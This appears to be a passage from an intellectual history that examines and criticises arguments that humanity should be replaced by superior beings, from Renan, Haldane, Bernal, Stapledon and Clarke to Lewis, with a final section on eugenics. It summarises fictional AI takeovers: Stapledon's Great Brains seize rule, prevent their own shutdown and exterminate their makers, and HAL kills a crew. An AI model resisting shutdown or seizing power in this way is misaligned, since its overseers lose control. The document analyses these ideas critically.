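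His friend Eudoxe objects that no human brain could hold so much knowledge. Théoctiste replies that scientists could make better brains. Gardeners get double flowers by transforming a plant's reproductive organs, and physiologists might similarly redirect the body's reproductive energy to the brain. The results would be "dévas", after the Sanskrit word for gods. Each would be worth ten humans, live in artificial surroundings and cost a known amount of capital. The dévas would use people as people use animals. Théoctiste imagines a factory for them in central Asia, a rebuilt Asgaard, the home of the Norse gods.

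Théoctiste does not intend ordinary people to benefit, and he doubts that society exists for the well-being and liberty of its members. He wants reason to rule the world, and thinks a few minds are enough to hold it. He thinks everyone else should be happy to serve, and even pictures willing victims going to be vivisected with flowers on their heads. Eudoxe asks why a superior humanity should not benefit everyone. Théoctiste never answers him, and goes on to describe the single being.

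Théoctiste promises that the dévas' power would be harmless, because they would embody goodness and truth. His only argument is that intellectual superiority brings moral and religious superiority with it, which is doubtful, since some brilliant people are dishonest.

In his preface Renan disclaimed all his speakers' opinions and described the dialogues as conversations between the lobes of his brain. But he also wrote there, in his own voice, that races are unequal and that black people are made to serve the white race's great projects, though he condemned American slavery. So he shared some of Théoctiste's belief in natural masters. Still, it is safer to attribute the ranking and the welcome to Théoctiste than to Renan. Théoctiste also imagines control succession, since people survive as servants. His dévas are living beings, though he once suggests that science might replace animals with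 "higher mechanisms".

### Haldane's colonists on Venus

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed growing embryos outside the womb, partly as a tool of eugenics (Harper, *Elites Against Extinction*, 2021). In "The Last Judgment" (1927; reproduced by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2016), he imagined what deliberate breeding might achieve over forty million years. Most of the essay is a history lesson for children on Venus, broadcast after human life on Earth has ended.

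In the story, people on Earth run their machines on tidal power. The energy comes from the planet's rotation, so the days lengthen. The tides also push the moon forward along its orbit, which moves it further away. By about the year 18 million, the day is as long as the month and the moon hangs motionless over America. But the sun raises tides too, and these go on slowing the Earth until it turns more slowly than the moon circles it. The tides raised by the moon now hold it back, so it sinks towards the Earth, breaks up and buries the tropics.

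People have millions of years' warning. But they live for three thousand years, have almost abolished pain and have stopped their own evolution. They mind the death of their species less than their own deaths. A few hundred thousand disagree and breed themselves for life on Venus. Eleven of their 1,734 large projectiles land safely. The colonists destroy the planet's native life with specially made bacteria and become parts of a "super-organism". A new sense lets them hear the community's voice by radio at all times, even when they are asleep, and they lose the capacity for pity. The last crew to arrive can no longer interbreed with them, so they use the crew for experiments.

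The Venusian narrator sees little reason to regret the end of the old human race, because "happiness does not summate", meaning that ten million happy people do not have a million times the happiness of ten. By the same reasoning, a massacre of ten million would be little worse than a massacre of ten, since nobody experiences the total of ten million deaths any more than the total of ten million people's happiness.

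Haldane did not share the narrator's ideals. In an epilogue he called Venus a "monstrous ant-heap" and said his own ideal lay somewhere between it and the self-absorbed Earth. He meant the story to teach that the future will not be what we wish, because nature does not conform to our ideals even though it produced them. He also wanted readers to think on a larger timescale, since recorded history is as short compared with the age of the Earth as two or three days are compared with recorded history. He argued that if a good life means serving a plan greater than oneself, people should realise how large that plan might be.

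Haldane therefore accepted only that another kind of being might replace us. The Venusians are the ones who rank themselves above us and welcome the replacement, and they are flesh and blood, not machines. Yet they come off better in the plot than in his epilogue, because the only survivors are those who gave up happiness and pity. People on Earth could have kept both and used less tidal power.

### Bernal's globes and cylinders

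The crystallographer J. D. Bernal (1901–1971) thought that Haldane's favourite method, breeding, was too slow and could never overcome the limits of flesh and blood. His short book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) names three enemies of reason: the physical world, the body, and our desires and fears.

To overcome the first, people would leave the Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy. They would hollow out an asteroid and use the material to build a globe ten miles across, with a transparent shell to let in sunlight. Twenty or thirty thousand people would float inside. Bernal compared the globe to an enormous single-celled plant, because it would feed on light, repair its skin and reuse all its waste. It would also reproduce, by building a new globe against its outer surface until the new one could function on its own. The colonies would then compete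 for sunlight and meteoric matter, which might eventually drive one of them to another star.

The globes evolve, but at first they only house ordinary people. The successor appears in the chapter on the body, where Bernal, like Butler, starts by treating tools as additions to the body. An ape that picked up a stone had temporarily changed its body. Clothes and spectacles were more permanent additions, and the decisive step would be to put a foreign object inside living tissue. He thought a civilised worker's limbs were parasites that used nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food.

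Bernal supposed that an eminent physiologist would one day break his neck and have to choose between his body and his life. Surgeons would keep his brain alive and connect its nerves to instruments. Later, such an operation might become a normal part of life. A person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in a "larval" stage of dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergo the unpleasant operation. Afterward his brain would sit in a short cylinder, bathed in fluid and supplied by an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system. His eyes would look into a box that could connect them to telescopes or microscopes, and he would have jointed attachments like a crustacean's. He might live for three hundred or even a thousand years.

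Bernal reasoned that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect it to another person's brain. Several linked brains would gradually form a compound mind, in which each kept some individuality. New members would replace those who died, but the memories of the dead would remain in the common stock, so the compound mind need never die. Synthetic parts would then take over from brain cells, one at a time, until nothing organic was left. He thought consciousness would continue throughout, and that the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old. This new life might eventually turn into light, much as Tsiolkovsky's perfected beings turned into radiation.

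Bernal's mechanical successors begin as particular people, unlike those most successionists propose. He expected artificial life to aid human activity and did not want it to evolve freely except in experiments. But continuous consciousness would help only those who had the operation.

### Whether normal man is a dead end

Bernal wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end", while mechanical man is "more in the true tradition of a further evolution". He reasoned that the human body and mind must sooner or later limit what people can do, and that mechanised people would then have an advantage.

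The statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS, calls this "balderdash". He argues that ordinary people could operate the same instruments from outside, and that a brain in a cylinder is still a human brain. It would probably think worse, because brains evolved together with bodies and even a fever can disturb both. He adds that if our tools are already part of us, as Bernal said, they can evolve without our bodies having to change.

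Bernal had foreseen some of this. He admitted that a transformed man might at first perform worse than a healthy one, but said the transformed man would still be better off than a dead one. That gives a dying physiologist a good reason to have the operation, but it gives healthy people no reason to. In a later chapter Bernal conceded that the psychological effects might "wreck the whole organism". Shalizi's objection is stronger against the single brain in its cylinder than against the linked minds, because no handheld tool would let two people share a memory, though whether brains could be joined in this way was pure speculation in 1929.

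Even if mechanical man outperformed us, Bernal's claim that he belongs to the "true tradition" of evolution would need defending. Bernal had just told biologists not to treat evolution as almost divine, since it is only nature's way of reaching a shifting balance with the environment. Such a process has no tradition to follow. Ordinary people would be a dead end only in the sense that the next large change might start from somebody else.

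### Distaste and the human zoo

Bernal expected most people to hate these changes, and admitted of the distaste for the bodily ones, "I have felt it myself in imagining them." In the chapter on the devil, he argues that each new machine gives more power to the people who make it, and that so far they have always beaten their opponents. But he adds that faster change also provokes stronger feelings, and if hostility grew faster than the mechanisers' power, it could stop them. He advised each side to follow its own desires and accept that its opponents might be equally right, which is unusually fair to the opposition but odd advice if one side is a dead end.

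Bernal also considered a third possibility, that humanity would split. In his last chapter he gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". Scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would alter themselves. The rest would have peace, plenty and pleasant occupations, and psychologists would keep them docile while they believed they were free. By the time they noticed anything alarming, it would be too late for them to interfere.

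Verso's *Red Scientist* dates the book to the period before and during Bernal's conversion to Marxism. Bernal already expected scientists in a future Soviet state to gradually become the government. But he saw two obstacles to a split between scientists and the rest of humanity. The first was that science needs technicians and a constant supply of gifted recruits from outside. The second was that scientists feel they belong to humanity and would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He thought both obstacles would weaken with time.

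If the altered people and the old humanity had to share one world, the "better organized beings" would reduce the others' numbers in what Bernal called self-defence. If the altered people had moved into space, they could leave the Earth to the old humanity as "a human zoo", run so well that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

Bernal thought this should please both sides, since scientists would get knowledge and humanists would get the good life on Earth. But the arrangement depends on deceiving the humanists, which would be unnecessary if it really pleased them. Like Renan's Théoctiste, Bernal gave the masses no vote, though he kept them obedient with contentment rather than terror.

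Bernal predicted that mechanical beings would replace humans, and he ranked those beings above us. He was less clear about whether he welcomed the change. He called experiment "the essential quality of life", which suggests that he did, but he ended by asking whether people would turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires.

### Two plays on the same ending

*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, summarises the plot of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot". A factory makes robots from biochemical materials and sells them as cheap workers. They have no feelings and cannot reproduce. One of the factory's scientists gives some of them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. Human births have meanwhile almost stopped. The last people hold out in the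 factory and can bargain only with the formula for living material, without which the robots will wear out and leave no successors.

In Čapek's play, the robots kill their makers, but the formula for making more robots is lost. In the final scene two robots fall in love, and the last man alive sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. He blesses them because they have become capable of love, not for the efficiency their makers advertised. The play shows humans being replaced, but by creatures of flesh whom their makers valued for their low price, and it offers little reason to help bring such a change about. The plot alone doesn't show that Čapek expected such a catastrophe.

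In *The Last Evolution* (1932), a story by the American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell, machines succeed humanity but do not cause its extinction. By the year 2538 they do all the work, and humanity has dwindled from nearly ten billion to two million. Invaders from another star then attack. The machines fight for their makers but can save only two men, Roal and Trest, and the invaders' green rays kill everything else alive on Earth. Roal consoles himself that "the children of men still live". He adds that man was always a parasite, living first on plants and then on machines, and that it is better that he has gone. A machine called F-2 replies that the machines are humanity's heirs and will complete its dreams.

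Campbell's plot makes it easy to welcome the machines, because the invaders do the killing and nobody has to choose between people and machines. A dying man may be glad of an heir without having wanted to die. Roal also claims that our disappearance is an improvement, but he needs a better argument than the word "parasite", since it would apply equally to every animal that eats.

F-2 also learns that a maker cannot count on its successor's gratitude. It creates a being of pure force that calls matter inefficient and immediately attacks F-2. F-2 destroys this creature and makes another, which is gentle and sends the invaders home unharmed. Long afterwards F-2, now obsolete, accepts its end as Roal did.

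All four claims appear in the story. It ends with a note in which the unnamed person who presents F-2's record tells readers that machines are better than man. Campbell's own opinion is harder to determine. In "The Machine", which he published under a pseudonym in 1935, a machine looks after a human-like people until they become helpless and worship it. The machine then leaves so that they will have to learn to live without it.

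## Humanity as a passing stage in Stapledon and Clarke

A transitional species is one that matters mainly for what comes after it. Every species with living descendants is transitional in hindsight, but the fish that gave rise to land animals did not exist for that purpose. Some twentieth-century writers gave the idea a stronger sense, in which humanity's worth depends partly on its successor. They pictured humanity in three ways. In the first, it is one stage in a series with no highest stage, so its successors are as provisional as it is. In the second, it is a child that grows into something higher, so it does not really end, since the adult is the same individual. In the third, it is a tool that nobody needs to keep once it has done its job.

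The British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) imagined present-day humanity as one in a series of human species, each succeeding the last. Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), who admired him, wrote novels that treat present-day humanity as a childhood stage, and an essay that describes the intelligent machine as a tool that will succeed its makers.

### The Great Brains

*Last and First Men* (Stapledon, 1930) follows eighteen human species, beginning with our own, over some two billion years. Some of the species evolve, and others are created by their predecessors. The narrator belongs to the last species, which lives on Neptune and has learned to influence minds in the past.

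Stapledon's closest case to succession by AI begins with the Third Men, who worship life. Some of them want to make a mind better than their own. They stunt an embryo's body and enlarge its brain until it is twelve feet across, but the creature goes mad and dies after four years. Centuries later, the Third Men spread the cells of another brain through pigeon-holes in a concrete tower forty feet wide, with an electric pump for a heart. This Great Brain takes nearly fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent. Ten years later, he has learned everything his makers can teach him and has seen that much of it is foolish.

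He is curious and likes making things, but he feels no fear, anger, affection or gratitude. He solves social problems as a diversion, people ask for more of his advice, and he eventually becomes their autocrat without seizing power. He then has some ten thousand others like himself built, and the Third Men become their servants so slowly that they hardly notice.

After three thousand years the Brains' research stalls. They decide to multiply a thousandfold and to slaughter all useless animals, which the Third Men consider sacrilege. Most of the Third Men now want to switch the Brains off, and the rebels point out that they need only cut a few cables to stop the pumps, as they could have done for thousands of years. But the people closest to the cables are the Brains' devoted attendants, who refuse. The farmers withhold food instead, and some Brains starve. The Brains, however, have bred a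 docile variety of Third Men whom they control by telepathy, and with this army they kill the rest, except for a few specimens in cages.

The victory brings the Brains no new knowledge. Stapledon describes how they then torture their captives for thousands of years in search of a better kind of brain. They find instead that the captives value love, art and bodily activity with the same clear conviction with which the Brains value knowledge. They conclude that their blindness to values is a worse defect than their limited intellect, and that it comes from having too little body. Since they cannot cure it, they reason as follows:

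1. We care most about knowing.
2. Full knowledge requires minds that are both sharper and more broadly based than ours.
3. We cannot turn ourselves into such minds.
4. We should therefore make them, and attain knowledge through them.

This is a coherent argument for welcoming one's own replacement, and it doesn't require the Brains to have the feelings they lack. But it works only for someone who cares more that knowledge exists than about who has it. The Brains design the Fifth Men as a "transitional type", with a lifespan of about three thousand years, so that the new species will not mistake itself for life's final expression. Yet the Brains cannot live up to their own argument, and they try to tyrannise over the Fifth Men as soon as these become independent. The war destroys every Brain and brings back barbarism.

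The Third Men's mistake was to rank minds by intellect alone. The Great Brains were higher by that standard, but Stapledon has them discover for themselves what it left out. The Third Men had deliberately stunted the parts of the brain that supply sympathy, so the story does not show that every great intelligence would lack it. The story also does not show that such an intelligence would notice the lack, because Stapledon assumed that values are there to be perceived, much as colours are. Without that assumption, the Brains might have recorded the captives' loves as facts about captives and continued the experiments.

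### Decline and waste

The Fifth Men rebuild civilisation and surpass everyone before them. Stapledon writes that their ideals are as far beyond our understanding as ours are beyond an ape's. When they discover that the moon will fall, they have to move to Venus. This episode follows Haldane's 1927 story closely enough to suggest borrowing, though Stapledon's preface does not mention Haldane.

Venus already has inhabitants, who live in cities on the ocean floor and blow up the colonists' machines. The Fifth Men debate whether they may take the planet. They remember that Martians once invaded the Earth, no doubt believing themselves nobler than its people. They admit that the Venusians, whose minds they cannot understand, might be superior to them, but answer that one could say the same of jellyfish. They judge themselves the higher type on the available evidence. They also argue that the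 radioactive atoms the Venusians live on are running out, so colonisation would only hasten the Venusians' end.

Neither argument is good. The Venusians build cities, so they are not comparable to jellyfish. And if it is acceptable to kill beings who are doomed anyway, the Venusians could have justified killing the Fifth Men, whom the moon had doomed. The Fifth Men still exterminate the Venusians and decide that the deed was "terrible, but right". The narrator is less comfortable with it, and later says that men murdered the Venusians and counts them among those whose suffering makes the cosmos terrible as well as beautiful.

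Later species are often worse than earlier ones. The Eighth Men enjoy occasional wars as a tonic and are, in the narrator's opinion, the most philistine of all. When the sun threatens Venus, they hurriedly design the Ninth Men for life on Neptune but make them too delicate, and civilisation gradually gives way to savagery. For hundreds of millions of years, humanity's only descendants are animals. Some graze, others hunt or swim like seals, and one kind gathers in hard times to howl in response to a leader, with forelimbs pressed together. Eventually a rabbit-like species that took to the scrub to escape a kind of hound evolves new fingers from its knuckles and gives rise to the Tenth Men.

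The succession of human species in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* looks more like Gould's wandering lineages than Spencer's law of progress. It is not quite a random walk, since the narrator reports almost steady progress during the last four hundred million years. Then a diseased star infects the sun, and the Last Men die without successors. They can only release spores that might one day evolve into intelligent beings elsewhere. As radiation destroys their minds, they can no longer defend even this rationally, but they keep working because they once thought it right.

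The Last Men rank their own abilities far above ours, yet they come to see their most brilliant members and their prehuman ancestors as spirits "of equal excellence" in different circumstances. They spend much of their remaining time getting to know every past mind, including the worst, and call this their supreme act of filial piety. Fedorov also believed that the living have a filial duty to the dead, but he thought it required resurrecting them.

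The youngest of the Last Men compares humanity to a brief piece of music. The comparison shows how a passing stage can have value of its own, since the opening bars of a symphony are not merely a means of reaching the last chord. It may console people whose end is unavoidable, but it gives them no reason to hasten that end, because removing a movement does not improve a symphony.

### What a cosmic mind costs

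In *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon asked what purpose suffering might serve. An Englishman sitting on a hill leaves his body, joins with minds from other worlds, and becomes part of a mind that spans the whole cosmos. He then sees the Star Maker, who creates one universe after another and learns from each. The book's preface thanks Bernal for the idea of artificial planets.

As the cosmic mind, the narrator at first regards the misery of its small members calmly. He thinks they are drowsy creatures whose pain is justified by the clarity he contributes to reality. Then he glimpses the Star Maker's final and greatest universe, where a few of the highest beings suffer without consolation. They are his equals, and he finds their suffering intolerable and protests that no glory could redeem it.

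His protest also discredits his earlier calm. If a mind excuses the suffering of lesser beings because it is worth more than they are, it has to accept the same excuse from anything greater than itself, and the final universe is to his own roughly what a human being is to an atom. He also reports that many other universes reached a similar goal with far less suffering, so suffering on that scale was not necessary.

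The Star Maker does not answer him. It understands its creatures completely but values contemplation above love, and the narrator is appalled to find himself worshipping it. Back on the hill, he names two lights to guide him: his marriage, a "little glowing atom of community", and the cold light of the stars.

Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, reads the book as fundamentally depressive because each larger system the narrator discovers also fails. That is right about the universes but less so about the narrator, who wakes with a surge of joy and finds the struggle against fascism more urgent than before. Canavan also quotes lecture notes from the late 1940s in which Stapledon says he is loyal to man only because man is the best thing he knows, and writes, "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first."

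Stapledon therefore accepted that some beings are better than others and that humanity could be replaced, and in principle he would have welcomed a better successor. He did not expect that successor to be a machine. He judged successors by whether they were better, and by that standard the Great Brains failed.

### Clarke's children

According to Plokta's *Last and First Men/Last Men in London*, Clarke later wrote that no other book had as great an impact on his imagination as *Last and First Men*. Its influence shows in the scale of his fiction.

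In *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called Overlords take charge of the Earth. They end war, hunger and prejudice and make cruelty to animals a crime, as *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia* (2016) recounts. Decades later, human children begin to develop strange powers. They stop responding to their parents, lose their separate personalities, and join the Overmind, a vast cosmic intelligence, destroying the Earth as they leave. The adults have no more children and die out. The Overlords are far more intelligent than people but can never join the Overmind, so they help others to join it.

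The title of *Childhood's End* suggests that humanity grows up, but no individual in the book does. People who grow up remember being children, whereas Clarke's children forget their families and the adults stop mattering. Kulveit says most people want their own children to inherit the future. That happens in this novel, but it is no comfort, because the parents no longer recognise their children. Clarke did not ask readers to approve, and he put a note at the front saying that the book's opinions are not his.

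*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Clarke wrote as a film with Stanley Kubrick and as a novel, fits the image of childhood better. An alien monolith prompts a band of hungry ape-men to use tools. Three million years later, its makers transform an astronaut, David Bowman, into the Star-Child, who still remembers being Bowman. Lucas, in *Clarke's Utopian Vision*, finds *2001* optimistic and *Childhood's End* sombre, and Bowman's survival supports this reading.

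HAL, the intelligent ship's computer in *2001*, does not become humanity's successor. It kills most of the crew, and Bowman disconnects it. In the novel, the monolith's makers had once moved their minds into machines, but later gave these up and became radiation. Machinery was a passing stage for them too, as it may be for Bernal's linked minds.

### "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke gave machines a much larger part in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book of forecasts that began as a series of magazine essays. The chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man" contains an argument with five main steps:

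1. Tools invented man, since the apes that used them evolved into us.
2. Machines will become much more intelligent than their builders, and incomparably faster. Even less intelligent machines might escape our control by acting before we understood what they were doing, a danger Clarke took from Norbert Wiener.
3. People may at first combine with machines to form cyborgs, but the living part will eventually be a hindrance, and the partnership will discard it.
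4. Intelligent machines will not be hostile, because higher intelligence brings greater cooperativeness.
5. No individual lives for ever, so we should not expect our species to.

He concludes that we have nothing to regret or fear.

The first step is Butler's story of the ape and the stick. It supports Butler's conclusion that machines are our limbs, not our rivals, at least as well as it supports Clarke's.

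Whether the third step holds depends on what the living part hinders. It might well slow down a calculation or a voyage to another star, but most people do not live in order to calculate or travel, and their bodies do not keep them from enjoying a meal with friends.

Clarke, like Renan's Théoctiste, believes that great intelligence would be harmless, and he offers little more evidence for this than Théoctiste did. He suggests that people who imagine hostile machines are projecting their own aggression. Some may be, but Stapledon's Great Brains, whose story Clarke knew well, were not aggressive by nature. They killed the Third Men because they stood in the way of the Brains' research.

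The comparison with individual death is more appealing, but people who accept that everyone dies need not accept the end of the species. Part of what makes death bearable is that others will remember the dead, finish their work and look after their children. The end of the species would remove that consolation.

Clarke expects readers to find it bleak that humanity might end as a pampered specimen in a museum, even one as large as the Earth, but he cannot share the feeling. He closes with Nietzsche's image of man as a rope over an abyss, stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and adds that this will be a noble purpose to have served.

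The quotation is accurate enough. Zarathustra also says that people are a bridge and not a purpose, but Clarke does not contradict him, because a rope can serve a purpose without being one. But Clarke's successor is a machine that thinks better than we do, whereas Nietzsche's overman is a human being who has mastered himself, or at least an ideal for human beings. Zarathustra also loves those who risk the crossing, while Clarke's people stay behind in comfort with nothing left to strive for. That makes them much more like the last man, whom Zarathustra despises.

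The essay contains all four claims: machines will replace us, they are higher than us, they are higher because they are more intelligent, and we should accept this gladly. Clarke jokes a good deal, but he is writing non-fiction in his own name and adds no note disowning the opinions. That makes him the earliest writer in this history who clearly held the whole view. He welcomes the replacement but does not urge anyone to hasten it.

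### Lewis against Weston

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, had attacked this kind of loyalty well before Clarke's essay. He wrote in a 1938 letter that *Last and First Men* and an essay by Haldane had spurred him to write *Out of the Silent Planet*, and that both had a "desperately immoral outlook". He gave that outlook to the novel's Weston, a physicist who wants to seize Mars for humanity and is ready to kill its inhabitants.

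The angel who rules Mars questions Weston about what he loves and concludes that he loves no complete creature, only the seed. The angel reasons that Weston cannot love the human body or mind, because he expects his descendants on other planets to change in both, and he cares nothing for minds in other species. Nor does he love living people, since he was willing to sacrifice his companion Ransom.

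This is a strong argument against anyone who claims loyalty to humanity but is indifferent to every feature humans have. It is weaker against Stapledon's Last Men, who scatter an actual seed but also try to love every past person, and who bear the burden of the sowing themselves. Stapledon would also have denied that descent matters, since he was ready to put Martians first.

Lewis addressed that position in *Perelandra* (1943), the second book of the trilogy. Weston has given up his loyalty to the human race and now serves a spiritual force that drives evolution forward. Ransom asks whether he would obey if the force told him to commit murder, betray England to the Germans, or print lies in a scientific journal. Weston says yes each time. A decent follower of life's advance would refuse, but would then be judging that advance by some other standard, as T. H. Huxley had said people must.

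The same year, Clarke wrote to Lewis to complain about his portrayal of people interested in space travel. Lewis replied that few scientists were Westons yet but that the outlook was on its way. He also said that Stapledon's *Star Maker* ended in "sheer devil worship", a harsh judgment given that the narrator protests before he worships.

*The Abolition of Man*, also from 1943, makes the argument in nonfiction. Lewis wrote that what we call man's power over nature is usually the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. If one generation learns to shape its descendants' minds as it likes, those descendants are its subjects rather than its heirs. And if the shapers have dismissed all inherited morality as mere conditioning, they have only their own impulses to guide their choices, and everyone is then subject to nature in the form of those impulses.

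The argument works against people who reject every moral standard, but it does not rule out improving future people for acceptable reasons. Parents who have their children vaccinated are also shaping them, and they do it for the children's sake.

### Haldane's reply and Lewis's answer

Haldane (1946) reviewed Lewis's whole trilogy in *Auld Hornie, F.R.S.* (the title makes the devil, by his Scottish nickname, a Fellow of the Royal Society). He praised the storytelling but criticised the science and the portrayal of scientists. In the last volume, *That Hideous Strength*, devil-worshippers run a scientific institute and take orders from a severed head. Haldane read Lewis as saying that applying science to human affairs can only lead to hell, and he thought this message would obstruct people trying to organise the world's food supply. When someone objected that scientists treat human beings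 as animals, he readily agreed, adding that the young mosquitoes in his laboratory had a lower death rate than human babies in most countries and that he wished the babies had as good a chance.

Haldane also objected to Lewis's remark that one can put a wrong sum right only by going back to the mistake. He had just solved an equation by iteration. He guessed 0.06, put it into a formula that returned 0.0629, put that result back in, and soon arrived at 0.06261. With this method, later steps correct a small slip along the way. He thought that people solve moral problems in much the same way.

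This attractive picture of reform fits the redesign of human beings badly, though it fits something like housing policy. Iteration corrects errors because the equation stays the same. If each generation changed the instincts by which the next one judges, the equation would change along with the answers. Haldane's own colonists on Venus lost the capacity for pity, and then none of them could notice that anything had gone wrong.

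Haldane's review says almost nothing about Weston's philosophy and treats him simply as a man who wants to colonise Mars. But Haldane wrote in passing that a better future must be better "for all mankind", a condition Weston would not have accepted. Haldane and Lewis were therefore closer on the point that most concerned Lewis than either seems to have noticed.

Lewis drafted an answer but never published it. According to the introduction to *A Scientist Strikes Back*, it appeared in 1966, after both men had died, with its last page or two missing, and Haldane presumably never saw it. Haldane had accused him of thinking democracy impossible. Lewis replied that he was a democrat because he thought no person or group good enough to have unchecked power over others. He said he was attacking the belief that our species must survive even if it has to lose pity, happiness and freedom to do so.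 He denied that he was attacking scientists. He admitted that he might not find any writer who stated this belief outright, but he sensed it in Stapledon and in Haldane's story about Venus, though he acknowledged that Haldane had disowned the Venusians' ideal. Clarke's essay, published the year before Lewis died, went further than this belief, because Clarke did not even insist that our species survive.

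## Eugenics and social Darwinism as ancestors

Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) describes the coming century in the voice of a student looking back on it. In a passage Harper quotes, the student explains that growing embryos outside the womb saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Many educated people at the time shared this fear, which was part of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Some critics now argue that the wish to build machine successors descends from eugenics.

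### Galton's good specimens

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development* (1883), from the Greek for "well born". He had noticed that eminent judges, scientists and poets often had eminent relatives, and concluded that children inherit talent. Such families also gave their children money, schooling and useful connections, but he thought these mattered much less. He therefore thought people could breed for talent as they bred horses for speed. Positive eugenics encourages people with desirable traits to have more children, and negative eugenics stops people with undesirable traits from having any.

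Galton hoped to replace natural selection with something gentler. In a 1904 lecture in London, he said that "what Nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly". He also wanted a standard of improvement that did not depend on anyone's morality, so he imagined a debate among the animals in a zoo. He thought they would never agree about right and wrong, but would all agree that it is better to be a good specimen of one's kind than a bad one.

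This standard only lets us rank members of the same kind, so we can't use it to place lions above sheep or machines above people. Galton himself did not keep to it. In his earlier *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he graded whole races by ability, placing the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the English of his day and Africans about two grades below them.

### The quarrel over social Darwinism

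Social Darwinism is a label, mostly used by critics, for applying ideas of natural selection or struggle to human society. Writers have used it for the defence of free markets, for colonial conquest and for eugenics, which do not fit together well. Spencer wanted governments to leave people alone so that competition could improve them, whereas eugenicists wanted to intervene because they believed that medicine and charity had stopped natural selection from working.

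The American historian Richard Hofstadter popularized the label in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). He argued that Spencer and the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner gave late nineteenth-century conservatives a scientific-looking defence of unregulated competition. One of his examples is a speech that compares building a large business to growing an American Beauty rose by sacrificing the early buds. Hofstadter credited the speech to the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, but Rockefeller's son gave it.

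Robert Bannister replied in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979) that hardly anyone had held the doctrine. Businessmen usually defended their fortunes by appealing to hard work, religion or ordinary economics. Reformers invented the social Darwinist as an opponent, and many of them used Darwin to argue for cooperation or regulation.

Bannister was right that almost nobody called himself a social Darwinist, but people can hold a view without accepting its name. Sumner, for example, said that the only alternative to the survival of the fittest is the survival of the unfittest. Social Darwinism seems to have existed but to have been less common and less unified than Hofstadter's readers came to believe.

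Calling successionism social Darwinist therefore settles little. Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things will gain power is a forecast. If he inferred that they would deserve power because they had gained it, Moore's objection to Spencer would apply.

### What the laws did

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. The eugenics movement was respectable enough to hold its second international congress at the American Museum of Natural History in New York in September 1921, as Turda (2022) notes in *Legacies of eugenics*.

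The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Carrie Buck's foster parents had sent her to an institution at seventeen, after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her. The state's witnesses described Buck and her mother as feeble-minded, and a social worker thought the baby, Vivian, was not quite normal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died at eight.

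Holmes argued that the power to compel vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. But a vaccine also protects the person who receives it. American officials sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic sterilisation laws, and Seen & Unseen puts California's share at over 20,000.

The German sterilisation law of July 1933 covered schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, severe alcoholism and "congenital feeble-mindedness", among other conditions. Special courts ordered the operations, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. From 1939 the regime also killed disabled people. Its staff murdered some 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941, and doctors and nurses killed many more by starvation and drugs. Historians usually estimate the total, including occupied countries, at between 200,000 and 300,000.

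Even without the killing and the coercion, negative eugenics would have achieved much less than its supporters promised. Suppose that people have a condition only if they inherit two copies of a certain gene. Let *q* be the proportion of harmful copies among all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a proportion *q*² of them will have the condition. If none of those people have children, *q* falls to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation, so that after *n* generations

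1/*q*ₙ = 1/*q*₀ + *n*.

For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, *q*₀ is 0.01 and 1/*q*₀ is 100. To halve the number of cases, 1/*q* has to reach about 141, which takes 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The decline is slow because about one person in fifty is a healthy carrier, to whom the law does not apply.

The British geneticist R. C. Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, answered that more common conditions would decline faster at first, especially if affected people tended to marry one another. He was right, but "feeble-mindedness" was not a single inherited condition. Officials applied the word to people who were poor, badly schooled or, like Buck, pregnant and unmarried.

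### Supporters on the left and the right

Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. *From eugenics to scientific racism* names the economist John Maynard Keynes, the socialist Haldane, the Manchester Guardian, and William Beveridge, who designed Britain's welfare state. A Labour member of Parliament introduced a sterilisation bill in Britain in 1931, but the House of Commons rejected it. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people, not all of them against their will, between the 1930s and the 1970s, mostly under Social Democratic governments.

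On the right, the physician Charles Bond compared the poor to "parasitic cancer cells" in his 1928 Galton Lecture. By contrast, Harper points out that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Julian Huxley spoke out against racial eugenics and the Nazi programme. Many on the left thought eugenics could help end inequality.

Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, had the most ambitious plan. He argued in 1932 that nobody could identify good genes in an unequal society, because poverty hides talent. He moved to the Soviet Union, and in *Out of the Night* (1935) he proposed that women could choose to conceive with the sperm of outstanding men. Within a century or two, he thought, most people could have the inborn quality of Lenin, Newton or Beethoven. In 1936 he sent the idea to Stalin, who disliked it, and Muller left the country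 the next year.

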